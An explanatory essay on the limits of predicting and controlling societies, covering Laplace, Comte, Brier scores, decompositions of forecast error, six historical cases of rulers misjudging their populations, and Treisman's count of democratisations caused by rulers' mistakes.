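# Can Intelligence, Data or Modelling Predict and Control Societies?

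## What it would mean to predict or control a society

Philosophers, rulers and social scientists have long asked whether anyone could foresee what a large population will do, and direct it. In this debate, a prediction is a statement made beforehand about what will happen, or how probable it is, that can be checked against the outcome. Control is the power to bring a population to a chosen outcome, whether or not anyone can foresee how it will get there. People who hoped for one have usually hoped for both, and have supposed that they lacked only intelligence, data or mathematics. Artificial intelligence has revived this hope because AI systems now make forecasts and simulate populations, and some writers expect a superintelligence, a hypothetical system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task.

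The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the classic statement of the hope of predicting society in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1902 in its English translation). He imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object at one instant, and could do the calculations. For such a mind "nothing would be uncertain", including what people would do, since he thought that even the freest will cannot act without a motive. His evidence came from astronomy. Edmond Halley had recognised the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 as a single body and predicted its return for 1758 or 1759. Alexis Clairaut then worked out how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its orbit, and the comet passed the sun in 1759, roughly when he had calculated. Laplace believed that a molecule of air moves just as lawfully as a planet, and that only our ignorance makes the two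 look different. He expected that humans would always remain "infinitely removed" from the intelligence he described.

Auguste Comte, who helped found sociology in the 1830s, wanted to find laws that would make society predictable, as astronomers had done for the sky. In *On the Positivistic Approach to Society*, he held that social events follow "invariable natural laws" and made foresight the test of whether the study of society was a science. He expected predictions to be less exact than in astronomy because society is more complex.

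The hope reached its most complete form in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* stories (*Astounding*, 1942 to 1950). The mathematician Hari Seldon invents "psychohistory", which treats the people of a galactic empire as a physicist treats a gas. Nobody can follow one molecule, but the average of billions obeys simple laws. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Psychohistory* entry quotes the stories' condition that the people must not know about the analysis. Seldon predicts the empire's fall but cannot prevent it. He has a good deal of control over what follows, because he finds a way to shorten the dark age. Turchin, who builds mathematical models of history under the name "cliodynamics", also works with large masses of people, but he rules out precise forecasts decades ahead like Seldon's. His reason is what mathematicians have learned since the 1970s about chaos, the exponential growth of small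 initial differences.

### Different things people mean by "predict"

Suppose a government plans to end a petrol subsidy. An adviser might predict a single event, such as crowds blocking the capital's main road before 1 March, and by that date the prediction will be right or wrong. She might instead put the chance of a blockade at 30%, which no single outcome can refute. Or she might predict an aggregate (petrol sales this year will be 5% lower than last year) or a trend (sales will keep falling for a decade). Someone can be very good at one of these kinds of prediction and very bad at another.

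Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, complain that enthusiasts for new methods routinely blur the differences between prediction tasks. Predicting the number of flu cases in a city a few days ahead is much easier than predicting the next pandemic months ahead, and success at the first is no evidence that the second is possible. They also describe a study by Bakshy and others of how far posts spread on Twitter, which measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation in an outcome that a model accounts for. An R² of 0 is no better than guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The model predicted the average spread of similar posts almost exactly (an R² of about 0.98), but it was too inaccurate to rely on for any individual post (about 0.34).

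The averages of a crowd behave like those of a gas, as psychohistory assumes, only when its members act more or less independently. If ten thousand people each toss a fair coin to decide whether to join a march, the turnout will fall between 4,900 and 5,100 about 95 times in 100. If one person tosses a coin and all the others copy her, each individual still has a 50% chance of marching, but the turnout will be either ten thousand or zero, and a larger crowd would be no easier to predict.

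A forecast can also depend on the wording of its target. Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, point out that it is easier to predict how a person will vote at the next election than three elections from now, and that predicting "whether somebody will have a child" is a different task from predicting "when".

Predicting what an intervention would do is harder. Police vans in a square are a good sign that a demonstration will take place there, but sending the vans home would not cancel it. Martin and colleagues make a similar point about films. Opening-weekend takings predict a film's total takings well, and a studio can use them to adjust its marketing, but they don't help someone who wants to make a successful film in the first place. To say what ending the petrol subsidy would do, the adviser has to compare a future in which the government ends it with one in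 which it does not. Only one of these will happen, so no one can ever check the comparison directly.

Medicine gets around this with controlled comparisons. Laplace described one in which doctors give each treatment to an equal number of patients in similar conditions, and it becomes clearer which treatment is better as the numbers grow. Comte thought nobody could do the same for society, because disturbing one part disturbs all the rest, so the experimenter can never isolate the cause. He proposed to learn from revolutions and other upheavals instead, as physicians learn from disease. He was too pessimistic about small interventions, because governments have since randomised welfare payments and school programmes across villages. But a government that ends a petrol subsidy nationwide can't compare the result with an identical country that kept the subsidy.

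Prediction and control can each exist without the other. Astronomers could predict the return of Halley's comet but could not change its path. A thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees without forecasting the weather. Control sometimes makes prediction easy. A state that gets everyone to drive on the left can predict which side of the road a stranger will use without knowing anything about her character.

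Comte held that people can modify events only by knowing the laws that govern them, which makes knowledge the source of power. But he also held that society can be predicted only because political action has limits, since a legislator who could disturb events at will would make them unpredictable. The two claims are compatible if, as he believed, rulers can change society only within narrow limits. Still, the argument about legislators applies best to an outside observer who does not know what the legislator will do, because a ruler who could bring about whatever he chose would have little trouble predicting it.

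Controlling a society takes much more than influencing it. If a government cuts a subsidy and falls as a result, the cut has changed the country a great deal, but not in a direction anyone in that government chose.

### How to score a probability

If the adviser says 30% and the blockade happens, she was not exactly wrong. To judge her, one needs many forecasts and a rule for scoring them. The usual rule is the Brier score, after Glenn Brier, the meteorologist who proposed it in 1950. Write the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, subtract it from the stated probability, and square the gap:

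$$\text{Brier score} = (\text{forecast} - \text{outcome})^2$$

A forecast of 0.3 scores $(0.3-1)^2 = 0.49$ if the blockade happens and $(0.3-0)^2 = 0.09$ if it does not. Lower is better. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time, and the forecaster's overall score is the average across all her questions. (Some tournaments add up the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", which doubles all these numbers.)

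Whether a given average score is good depends on the base rate, which is how often that kind of event happens in that class of cases. Suppose that ten of a hundred governments will fall this year. A pundit who predicts that none will fall is right 90% of the time and has a Brier score of 0.10, but his forecast is uninformative. A second forecaster knows only the base rate and gives every country a 10% chance. Her score of 0.09 looks excellent next to the 0.25 of someone who gives every country 50%, but she cannot tell which governments are more likely to fall.

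Her forecasts are also perfectly calibrated. Events that a calibrated forecaster puts at 70% happen about 70% of the time, and 10% of the governments she put at 10% fell. Calibration is worth having, but a forecaster can achieve it without distinguishing between cases. Suppose a third forecaster picks out twenty shaky governments and gives each a 40% chance of falling, and gives the other eighty 2.5% each. If eight of the twenty and two of the eighty then fall, he is just as well calibrated as she is, but his score is 0.0675, a quarter lower than hers, because he knew something about particular countries. Any claim that an expert or a machine predicts politics well should include a comparison with forecasts like hers, because almost any forecaster can score well when the events are rare.

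### Error that better methods could remove, and error that they could not

Even a perfect forecaster will not score zero if the world leaves her with real uncertainty. Suppose that, given everything she can know, an event has probability $p$, and that she states $q$. Her expected Brier score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The term $(q-p)^2$ is reducible error. It is zero if she states $q = p$, and any other number makes her expected score worse, so the rule rewards honesty. The term $p(1-p)$ is irreducible error, which stays the same whatever number she states. For an event with a true chance of 70%, it is 0.21.

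But "true chance" here means the chance *given everything she can know*, and the difficulty is that this chance changes as she learns more. Laplace imagines three urns, A, B and C, one holding only black balls and the other two only white. A person who knows nothing more should say that the probability of drawing a black ball from C is one third. If she learns that A holds white balls, she should say one half. If she also learns that B holds white balls, she can be certain that the ball from C will be black.

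With no further information, the irreducible error is $\frac{1}{3}\times\frac{2}{3}$, or about 0.22. If she looks into urn A before she answers, one time in three she will find black balls and know that C is white, which leaves no error. Two times in three she will be left with a fifty-fifty guess and an error of 0.25, so the average error is about 0.17. If she looks into B as well, the error is zero. The balls have not changed, so the 0.22 was irreducible only for someone who could not look inside the urns, and it is wrong to describe it as a property of urn C.

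Yan and Rahal apply this reasoning to research on people's lives. They split the error of a prediction into four parts, which one can write in simplified notation as

$$\text{outcome} - \text{prediction} = \delta_{\text{model}} + \delta_{\text{outcome data}} + \delta_{\text{input data}} + \varepsilon.$$

Take a model that predicts people's incomes at age 30. It may have the wrong form, for example a straight line where the real relation bends. It may have learned from records in which people misreported their incomes. Its inputs may be inaccurate or may leave out things that matter, such as whom a person's parents know. All three are reducible in principle, and researchers reduce them at different speeds. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is whatever randomness would remain with perfect data and the true formula. (The split assumes that the relation between inputs and outcomes holds still, which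 in a changing society it may not.)

Nobody can observe $\varepsilon$ separately. A researcher sees only the total error and cannot tell how much of it could be removed with data that no one has yet thought to collect. Yan and Rahal conclude that researchers should make only tentative claims about predictability, and always relative to current data and technology. This seems right, since failed forecasts cannot prove that an outcome is unpredictable. The same caution applies to optimism, because past improvements do not prove that the remaining error will go away. Yan and Rahal also allow that some outcomes may be entirely random and that some data may be impossible to collect.

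Martin and colleagues illustrate the same alternative with a comet and a die. If social outcomes are like the return of a comet, enough effort will correct any failure of prediction, but if they are like the roll of a die, even a perfect forecaster can only state the odds. For Laplace, the die obeys the same mechanics as the comet, so an intelligence that knew exactly how it left the hand could predict every roll. On the standard reading of quantum mechanics, even that intelligence would face some chance events, though it is far from obvious that these matter much to elections. A ruler, however, can use only the facts he can get before he has to decide. His subjects' private thoughts may be definite, but if he cannot learn them in time, they add to his irreducible error.

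### Three positions

On one view, society follows laws that enough data and computation will reveal. Laplace and Comte held this about the world, whether or not they thought humans could complete the work. Defenders of this view attribute failed forecasts to ignorance, which more research can correct. Yan and Rahal do not go this far, but they write that people's life trajectories "may be trivial to predict in the future", and they note that large language models have grown systematically more accurate with size and data.

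Opponents answer that some limits hold for any mind, however intelligent. Martin and colleagues conclude from their work on Twitter that predictions of success would remain well short of certainty even with unlimited data, and they expect tighter limits in other social systems, where data is harder to get. Turchin's appeal to chaos is another argument of this kind. Karl Popper argues that nobody can foresee what people will come to know, and Friedrich Hayek argues that no planner can gather what millions of people already know.

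A third view is that detailed forecasts of society do fail, but that steering a society does not require them. A helmsman can hold a course by watching the ship's heading and correcting it, without predicting each wave. This view is compatible with either of the other views about prediction, and a long record of failed forecasts would not refute it. Its supporters have to show that someone has actually steered a population in a chosen direction.

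Laplace comes close to this view when he writes about governments rather than comets. He wrote that too many hidden causes act on human institutions for anyone to judge the results in advance, but that the results become clear with time, as do the means of repairing the harmful ones. He therefore wanted every branch of the administration to keep an exact record of what it tried and what happened, treating its measures as large-scale experiments. He also wanted governments to change long-standing institutions only with extreme caution, and above all to avoid sudden changes, because they know the faults of existing institutions but not the harm that a change may do. Correction after the fact works only if the damage appears in time and someone can still undo it.

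## Six rulers who misjudged a population

The rulers in the six cases below learned of their mistakes too late to make the kind of correction Laplace recommended. Each needed to know roughly how many people would act against him and how much they would risk, and each acted on a badly wrong estimate.

The six rulers went wrong for different reasons, and more data would have helped only some of them. A ruler may have no data on what people think, or he may have good data and misread it. His subordinates may bend their reports to please him, and a better survey won't help much then, because the distortion comes after the survey. Or there may be no settled opinion to find, because people decide what to do only when they see what others are doing. A poll taken a month earlier can be accurate and still give no warning of what people will do.

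These are famous failures, so they don't show how often rulers make such mistakes. The political scientist Daniel Treisman has tried to count them, and a later section covers his results.

### Iran, 1978

By 1978 Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, the Shah of Iran, had been on the throne for 37 years. He had oil revenue, a large army and a feared secret police, SAVAK. That January a newspaper article attacking Ruhollah Khomeini, a cleric living in exile, set off riots in the seminary city of Qom. Protests spread, strikes followed, and by the end of October oil production had fallen to a quarter of normal. The Shah left the country in January 1979 and never returned.

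It was well known that many Iranians were unhappy, but the Shah needed to know how many would keep marching after soldiers had fired on them. The CIA's *Analysis of NFAC's Performance on Iran's Domestic Crisis, Mid-1977* (1979), a once-secret post-mortem on the agency's analysts, explains why this mattered. If few people would risk being shot, the army could clear the streets with modest force, but if a great many would, soldiers would have to kill on such a scale that they might stop obeying. The political scientist Robert Jervis was the post-mortem's main author, according to the National Security Archive (2019), which collects declassified documents.

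The Shah had no good way of finding out what Iranians thought of him. In May 1978 the American embassy reported that he was wondering whether he was doing something wrong or the protesters were all crazy. "But there are so many of them," he said. "Can so many all be crazy?" The embassy also thought that he got too little feedback to realise how indecisive he had begun to look. The notes to a US House subcommittee report, which the Center for Israel Education has published, mention that in the spring of 1978 SAVAK officials feared that confrontations would become a growing threat to the government, so SAVAK does not seem to have told everyone that all was well. But the Shah may never have accepted that his people had turned against him. The CIA's *Intelligence Estimates on Iran, in Senior Review Panel Report on Intelligence Judgments* (1984) cites a former Iranian official who said that the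 Shah died believing in a joint Soviet and American plot.

The Shah's American allies did no better. On 23 August 1978 they had a draft intelligence estimate titled *Iran: Continuity Through 1985*. According to the CIA memorandum of 1984, estimates in this period considered only death, by illness or assassination, as a way the Shah's rule might end, and concluded that the monarchy would survive him. Lim's *Why The United States Was Caught Off Guard On Iran* quotes the CIA's judgement that August that Iran was not in a revolutionary or even a "prerevolutionary" situation. A text published by McGraw Hill gives a slightly different wording, taken from the press, which adds that the opposition could not be "more than troublesome". The draft was never approved, and the CIA formally dropped it on 1 February 1979, the day Khomeini flew back to Tehran.

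Jervis found that the analysts had very little information. Iranian domestic politics had been a low priority for years, and reporting on religion had almost stopped in the mid-1960s. Khomeini was sending recorded speeches into the country, but the Americans had transcribed only one of the cassettes and did not know how widely the others circulated. They knew the views of the elite but lacked the information they needed about the views of the wider population. They were also in close touch with SAVAK, and according to the 1984 memorandum, this long relationship had coloured American views.

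Still, some evidence was public. The government had tried to stage rallies in its own support, with little success. Merchants had closed the bazaars for the first time in over a decade. Crowds kept coming back after others had died. Jervis thought analysts should have used this evidence to judge how strongly people felt, since they could not ask people directly.

Two beliefs kept analysts from foreseeing the revolution. They expected the opposition to split, and they expected the Shah to use force if the situation became serious. Almost nothing short of a revolution could refute either belief, because the split or the crackdown might always come later. Analysts even took the Shah's restraint as a sign that the situation was not serious. The beliefs were also hard to reconcile, because a crackdown would probably have united the opposition. The second belief required predicting what one man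 would do when he had not made up his mind. Jervis wrote that even in retrospect it was hard to say why the Shah did not crack down.

He found no sign that analysts had knowingly slanted their reports to suit American policy, though he could not rule out a subtler influence. The State Department's own intelligence bureau was closer to the policy but doubted the Shah more than the CIA did. Journalists, who had no stake in the Shah's survival, were not much more pessimistic. Outside experts missed things too. In March 1978 the scholar James Bill forecast serious trouble for the Shah without mentioning religion.

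Jervis thought it unlikely that the analysts could have recognised the danger much before September. An excerpt from an earlier book of his, included with the post-mortem, argued that people who turn out to be right often handle the evidence no better than those who turn out to be wrong, but their prior beliefs happen to fit. Many of those who expected the Shah to fall opposed his rule, so analysts could dismiss their warnings as wishful thinking, and Jervis conceded that perhaps they were.

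Writers still argue about who deserves the blame. *Policy Perception and Misperception* traces the story of a great intelligence failure to a letter of 11 November 1978, in which President Carter complained about the intelligence he was getting, implying that policy was not at fault. The historian Ray Takeyh quotes a narrower admission from Stansfield Turner, then the CIA's director, who said the agency had not forecast that a 78-year-old exile would bring the different forces together. Turner's description seems better, because the CIA had reported inflation, corruption and clerical anger but had not expected secular students and merchants to follow an ayatollah. Some of those students and merchants probably had not expected it either. According to Jervis, many people who disagreed with Khomeini joined him because his was the only movement that could bring the government down.

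### Chile, 1988

Augusto Pinochet had ruled Chile since the coup of 1973. His own constitution required a Yes or No vote in 1988 on whether a single candidate, chosen by the junta, would govern for the next eight years. The National Democratic Institute's *Success Story* recounts that some members of the junta reportedly wanted a civilian, but Pinochet secured the nomination for himself. On 5 October more than 97% of registered voters took part, and nearly 56% voted No.

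He needed to know how people would vote in secret, which is much easier to measure than how many would face gunfire. But the dictatorship had made even this harder by suspending party politics. The historian Maximiliano Jara describes how the suspension cut politicians off from the public, so both the government and the opposition had to turn to polls. Jara's *Las encuestas del Centro de Estudios Públicos en la coyuntura plebiscitaria, 1987-1988* (2019) reports that most polls with links to the right predicted a wide victory for Yes, while the opposition's pollsters predicted that No would win.

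The one exception was the Centro de Estudios Públicos (CEP), a think tank on Pinochet's side, founded in 1980 by the regime's leading economic advisers and big business groups, which also predicted a No victory. Its director, Arturo Fontaine Talavera, wanted a "common thermometer" that all parties could use, although several people close to the CEP would have preferred private polls for their own camp. Private polls had misled the Chilean right in 1970, when they helped to persuade the conservative candidate, Jorge Alessandri, that he would win. This made his camp reluctant to accept a second round of voting, which he might have won after coming a close second to Salvador Allende in the first.

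The CEP's first survey, of 900 people in Santiago around the new year of 1987, was already bad news for the regime. About 67% wanted some form of democracy, 19% wanted to keep the existing system with changes, and only 4% wanted to keep it as it was. Yet most respondents also expected Pinochet to stay in power after 1989, and anyone who looked only at that result would have been reassured.

Newspapers that sympathised with the regime covered the survey selectively, emphasising how few Chileans now identified with the left, although hardly more identified with the right. According to Jara, the government's allies did not value the CEP's later polls either, because the results gave them less reason for hope.

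Meanwhile the state tried to produce the result it expected. According to the Country Studies account, provincial governors and mayors, all appointed by Pinochet, worked as his local campaign chiefs, while state television advertised the government's achievements. By late September the polls showed a likely No, and American officials were receiving reports that Pinochet would use as much violence as he needed to keep power, according to documents at the National Security Archive. If those reports were right, he had at least begun to doubt his own side's forecasts. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that on the night of the count the government's building fell silent and cabinet members slipped away. Pinochet tried to invoke emergency powers, but the other members of the junta refused.

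Pinochet had polling data, and opinion had leaned against him for well over a year. He had a choice of polls, and his supporters preferred the favourable ones. It is less clear why so many of those were wrong. Jara contrasts them with the CEP, which declined to actively support Pinochet through its surveys. This suggests that some pollsters skewed their results to help the campaign. Others may have conducted honest surveys, but people had good reason to tell a stranger that they would vote Yes. That would be preference falsification, which means publicly expressing a preference one does not hold.

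### Poland, June 1989

After a wave of strikes in 1988, Poland's communist leaders, under General Wojciech Jaruzelski, negotiated with Solidarity, the trade union they had banned under martial law. They wanted it to share the blame for painful economic reforms, and did not mean to risk their power. The deal of 5 April 1989 reserved 299 of the 460 seats in the lower house, the Sejm, for the party and its allies. Other candidates could compete for the remaining 161 and for all 100 seats in a new Senate.

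In the first round on 4 June, Solidarity won 160 of the 161 Sejm seats it could contest and 92 of the 100 Senate seats. After the second round it had all 161 and 99 in the Senate. The regime's worst humiliation came on the "national list", where 35 of its best-known figures ran unopposed and needed only half the vote. Voters crossed out their names, which one Warsaw woman told the Los Angeles Times was an "almost sensual pleasure" (*At a Round Table, the Party Seals Its Fate*). Only two of the 35 were elected. The prime minister, Mieczysław Rakowski, and the interior minister, Czesław Kiszczak, were among those who lost.

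The leaders had good information. According to the Institute of National Remembrance, the Polish state body that studies the communist past, surveys by the regime's own public opinion centre pointed to an inevitable defeat. But the centre's researchers and the politicians interpreted the data in very different ways. Andrzej Werblan predicted a dramatic defeat as early as March, while Zygmunt Czarzasty worried that the party might win by too much.

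On the day after the vote, Czarzasty told his colleagues that it had been a plebiscite, which they "had not been assuming", according to the Center for History and New Media's *Minutes No. 64 from an Expanded Meeting of the PZPR CC Secretariat*, a translation of the party leadership's record. At the same meeting, Rakowski admitted to "a false assessment of the situation", and another leader complained that the party had trusted the Church. The leadership had prepared for a vote on individual candidates rather than on forty years of communist rule, which called for a different forecast. The party put up candidates who were unknown or who ran against one another, while Solidarity put up exactly one for each seat. Some party members crossed out their own leaders, apparently without realising what would follow.

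CIA analysts had done much better from a distance. The CIA's *Poland* (1989), a brief dated the day before the vote, predicted that the opposition would win the Senate in a landslide and take most of the contested Sejm seats. The analysts had noticed that the party's rallies often drew dozens of loyalists while the opposition's drew thousands. Their colleagues had neglected this sort of public evidence in Iran. But the analysts were much too cautious about the consequences of the vote. They expected the party to keep broad control and called the election another milestone in its "slow decline". Less than three months later, Poland had a non-communist prime minister, Tadeusz Mazowiecki.

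Solidarity had not expected such a lopsided result either, the historian James Bjork writes in the Center for History and New Media's *Solidarity Comes to Power*. This is a little odd, because Solidarity's own polls gave it 65% to 70% of the vote. Where each seat goes to whoever has a majority, two-thirds of the vote, spread evenly over the country, wins nearly every seat. So part of the surprise came from both sides misjudging how votes would turn into seats. The rest came from experience, since the regime had put down every earlier wave of protest, and both its leaders and their opponents had learned to expect that it would do so again.

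### East Germany, 1989

Of the governments in these cases, East Germany's watched its people most closely. By 1989 the Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff and, by common estimates, between 170,000 and 190,000 unofficial informers, in a country of some 16 million. The historian Jens Gieseke, in Spiekermann's collection *The Stasi at Home and Abroad* (2014), reports that the ministry had more than 200 local offices and that the average office grew from 30 officers in 1972 to nearly 50 in 1989. In the city of Erfurt, Stasi staff opened about 3,000 of the 90,000 letters posted each day.

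Erich Honecker, who led East Germany's ruling party, needed to know whether a population that had been quiet since the 1950s would stay quiet. In the summer of 1989, thousands of East Germans fled west through Hungary. Then people who had stayed began to march, mainly in Leipzig on Monday evenings. On 9 October around 70,000 of them marched through the city, and the security forces did not intervene. Honecker lost power nine days later, and the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November.

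The Stasi had recorded a great deal of discontent. Gieseke's chapter in Spiekermann's collection describes reports full of criticism of wages, prices and shortages. Even in the 1970s, the quietest decade, reports on the public mood recorded resentment of the travel ban and the lack of democratic elections. But officers classed such grumbling by workers as "politically unclear" and rarely punished it. They reserved the label "hostile" for organised opposition, which was tiny. This classification was reasonable for finding dissidents but poorly suited to noticing that the harmless majority might become dangerous all at once.

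Having many informers did not guarantee knowledge either. In the village of Dabel, the Stasi spent years in the 1960s trying to find out who had painted hostile graffiti, some of it on the policeman's house. The historian Jan Palmowski later identified 46 informers among the villagers, yet officers never got the villagers to say who was responsible.

In *The Stasi and the East German Revolution of 1989*, Popplewell (1992) argues that the Stasi largely failed to see the revolution coming, rather than giving warnings that the party ignored. It shared the party's "ideological blinkers", gave the leaders a distorted picture of society and so encouraged them to resist reform. His best evidence is what Stasi analysts recommended during the crisis. In September 1989 they proposed a working group to prepare arguments for a political offensive, and in early October they complained that nobody was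 debating hard enough with the opposition. They still thought that people would calm down if the party explained itself more vigorously.

Former officers give a different account. One who had worked in the central unit that compiled the reports said that the information really did come from ordinary people. But district offices summarised it and regional offices condensed it again, until headquarters no longer saw the original. Most reports then went to the Stasi's own leadership and its minister, Erich Mielke. Another officer insisted that the service had reported shortages for years. Honecker said after his fall that he had paid the reports little attention because he could get the same information from Western media. He had already shown little interest in such news in 1979, when the party closed the polling institute that had worked for its Central Committee.

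The officers had an obvious motive to blame the politicians, and many of them felt betrayed in 1989. But their account and Popplewell's can both be true. The Stasi seems to have known quite well what people complained about. It attributed the complaints to Western influence and weak propaganda, as party leaders already did, and the layers of summary removed much of the detail that might have contradicted this explanation. If the reports reached Honecker intact and he dismissed them, he misread them, but if officers had already fitted them to the party's view of the world, the reports were distorted before he saw them, whether or not anyone lied.

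Neither version shows that the Stasi could have predicted October. On 31 August Mielke asked his regional commanders whether another uprising like that of 17 June 1953 was about to break out, and an officer told him it was not. The officer may well have been right about what people in his region intended that week. Gieseke describes a system that held steady for decades and then collapsed quickly under a mass movement of people who had been quiet until then.

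### Russia and Ukraine, February 2022

Vladimir Putin misjudged Ukrainians, whom he did not rule but expected to. When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, its columns drove towards Kyiv as if to take over a government rather than fight a long war. Two days later, a Russian state news agency published, and quickly withdrew, an article celebrating Ukraine's return to Russia. Putin's private expectations can only be inferred from such evidence, but the inference fits his written claim in 2021 that Russians and Ukrainians were one people.

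To plan a quick takeover, he needed to know whether Ukrainians would fight and whether their officials would stay at their posts. Finding out was largely the job of the FSB, Russia's main domestic security service, which also ran operations in Ukraine. The Washington Post reported in August 2022 that the FSB had commissioned polls there before the war, and that in one of them 84% of respondents said they would see a further Russian advance as an occupation and 2% as a liberation. Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, described another survey for the FSB that found widespread distrust of Ukraine's president and parliament.

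People's distrust of their own government doesn't reliably predict how they will treat a foreign army, but a planner who wanted good news could still find it in the second survey. Openly published polls pointed in the same direction as the 84% figure. In December 2021, a third of Ukrainians told the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology that they would resist a Russian intervention with weapons.

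It is not clear whether Putin saw the unwelcome numbers. Three days before the invasion, he publicly humiliated the head of his foreign intelligence service on television for a hesitant answer, and officials who watch such scenes learn what not to report. It is therefore plausible that officials distorted their reports, though outsiders can't yet distinguish this from honest misreading at lower levels.

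Fear of Putin cannot be the whole explanation, because many American officials, who had no reason to flatter him, also expected Kyiv to fall within days. Scott Berrier, who headed the US Defense Intelligence Agency, told senators in March 2022 that he had questioned the Ukrainians' will to fight and that this was a bad assessment. Part of that will formed after the invasion began. President Volodymyr Zelensky stayed in Kyiv, and within days about nine in ten Ukrainians told pollsters they supported him, roughly three times as many as in December.

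### Nepal, September 2025

On 4 September 2025 the government of Nepal's prime minister, K. P. Sharma Oli, ordered internet providers to block 26 social media platforms that had missed a deadline to register with the authorities, including Facebook, WhatsApp and YouTube. Officials presented the block as ordinary regulation. By 9 September Oli had resigned and the parliament building was on fire.

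Oli could find out what his population thought more easily than the Shah could, because Nepal had elections and a free press. For weeks young people had posted pictures contrasting the holidays and handbags of politicians' children with the lives of Nepalis who had to go abroad for work. Many families depended on the blocked apps to talk to relatives overseas. Mass protests had also recently driven out the leaders of two nearby countries, Sri Lanka in 2022 and Bangladesh in 2024. Oli seems to have thought he faced a noisy minority. On 7 September he told his party that the nation's independence mattered more than the jobs of a handful of people.

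The next day thousands of mostly young protesters gathered in Kathmandu, some in school uniform. Police fired on them, and 19 people died. The government lifted the ban that night, but the deaths had given the protesters a new grievance. On 9 September crowds burned the parliament, the main government complex and the homes of politicians, and Oli stepped down. More than 70 people died in all. Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, became interim prime minister on 12 September, after activists had debated candidates on the chat platform Discord.

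Any diagnosis of Oli's case has to be tentative, because there is much less documentation of what his security services told him beforehand than in the older cases. He could have foreseen a protest, and if he expected the ban to pass quietly, he misread the anger about corruption. But a survey on 3 September could hardly have measured support for burning down the parliament, because the events that produced that support had not happened yet. By the end of the week, much of the anger was about what the government itself had done, first the ban and then the shootings.

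### Where the errors lay

Lack of data was the main problem only in Iran. In Chile, Poland and Russia, someone had numbers that pointed in the right direction, and in East Germany the files were full of complaints. Better data collection alone would probably not have saved these rulers. They needed advisers willing to draw unwelcome conclusions, and they needed to listen to those advisers.

But these cases are open to hindsight bias, because one of many forecasts will usually turn out right, and a ruler cannot tell beforehand which one. Werblan and Czarzasty belonged to the same party and reached different conclusions about the same country. Even a correct forecast of opinion does not settle what people will do with it, as the CIA found in Poland. The table lists the most likely main error in each case, along with others that contributed.

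| Case | What the ruler or his side had | What they believed | Main error | What else contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 1978 | Contacts in the elite, almost nothing on mass opinion | The opposition would split, and force would work if needed | No data | Public signs misread; opponents united only during the year |
| Chile, 1988 | Friendly polls that foresaw Yes, and a few others that foresaw No | Most people would vote Yes | Probably reports bent to please | Unwelcome polls discounted |
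| Poland, 1989 | Surveys that pointed to defeat | Reserved seats and a strong party machine would keep them in control | Data misread | A plebiscite mood that surprised both sides |
| East Germany, 1989 | Mood reports from a vast network of informers | Discontent was manageable, and better propaganda would cure it | Disputed: reports bent to fit the party's view, or accurate reports ignored | People joined in as the crowds grew |
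| Russia, 2022 | Polls showing distrust of Ukraine's leaders but also hostility to an invasion | Ukrainians would put up little resistance | Data misread or reports bent; outsiders cannot yet tell which | Ukrainians rallied after the invasion began |
| Nepal, 2025 | Open criticism online and in the press; official warnings poorly documented | The ban would pass as regulation | Opinion that formed in the event | Anger about corruption misread |

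## How often rulers misjudge, and when they judge well

The most thorough attempt to count rulers' errors is Treisman's *Democracy by mistake* (2020), which covers only regimes that became democracies or moved a long way towards democracy. He concluded that most of their rulers had been trying to keep power and lost it through their own mistakes, rather than choosing to share it.

### Treisman's count

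Scholars disagree about what counts as a democratisation, so Treisman used eight definitions. Two require a large move towards democracy within three years, such as six points on the 21-point Polity scale. Three require a country to cross a line, for example by holding free elections in which at least half the men can vote. The other three require both. He found 316 episodes since 1800 that met at least one definition, but in 46 of these he could find no democratic reform. Chile, for example, crossed one of the lines in 1909 only because more men had learned to read and so met the literacy test for voters. Each definition covers between 51 and 183 of the remaining 270 episodes.

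He summarised every episode, using more than 2,000 sources in all, and judged which explanations fitted. He rated his confidence in each judgement on a five-point scale from "very probably no" to "very probably yes". His main figures count judgements in the top two grades, "probably" and "very probably".

A mistake, in his sense, is a choice that gave the ruler worse odds than some other feasible choice, so a failed gamble is not a mistake if it was the best option available. In a later essay for the magazine Asterisk, he gives the example of a ruler who picks an action with a 10% chance of saving his regime when another has a 20% chance.

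Treisman distinguishes mistakes of information, in which a ruler may reason well from false or vague beliefs, from mistakes of calculation, in which he has the facts right but still picks the worse option. General Leopoldo Galtieri of Argentina seems to have made a mistake of information when he invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, believing that Britain would not fight. A government would make a mistake of calculation if it knew that a sudden rise in petrol prices would bring it down and a gradual one would not, but chose the sudden rise anyway. More data could prevent only mistakes of information. Treisman does not count the two kinds separately, so we cannot tell from his figures how many of these regimes better information would have saved.

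At least one mistake probably contributed to democratisation in 67% to 85% of cases, depending on the definition, and in 74% on average. Treisman also tested five theories in which rulers choose democracy deliberately: to prevent a revolution by committing themselves to redistribution, to win votes for their own party, to motivate people to fight in a war, to reduce patronage, or to settle a long deadlock between factions. At least one of these fitted 22% to 39% of cases. Some cases fall into both groups because a ruler can make a mistake and then bargain, as Pinochet did in Chile after he lost his plebiscite.

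The online appendix to *Democracy by mistake* (2020) sorts the mistakes into ten types. Their shares add up to far more than 74% because many rulers made several mistakes.

| Type of mistake | Example | Average share of cases | Range across definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceding too much, or to the wrong people | Sudan's General Abboud allows student debates, 1964 | 10% | 8–12% |
| Refusing concessions that would have divided the opposition | Louis-Philippe of France rejects a wider franchise, 1848 | 13% | 9–15% |
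| Repression that provokes more opposition | Shootings of students and a professor in Bangladesh, 1990 | 22% | 16–29% |
| Too little repression, surveillance or censorship | Leaders go on holiday as unrest spreads | 12% | 10–15% |
| A major failure of domestic policy | Haiti's Duvalier televises his wife's lavish ball to a hungry country | 18% | 15–23% |
| Mishandling an election or referendum | Guatemala's official candidates get 4,000 more votes than were cast, 1944 | 22% | 19–27% |
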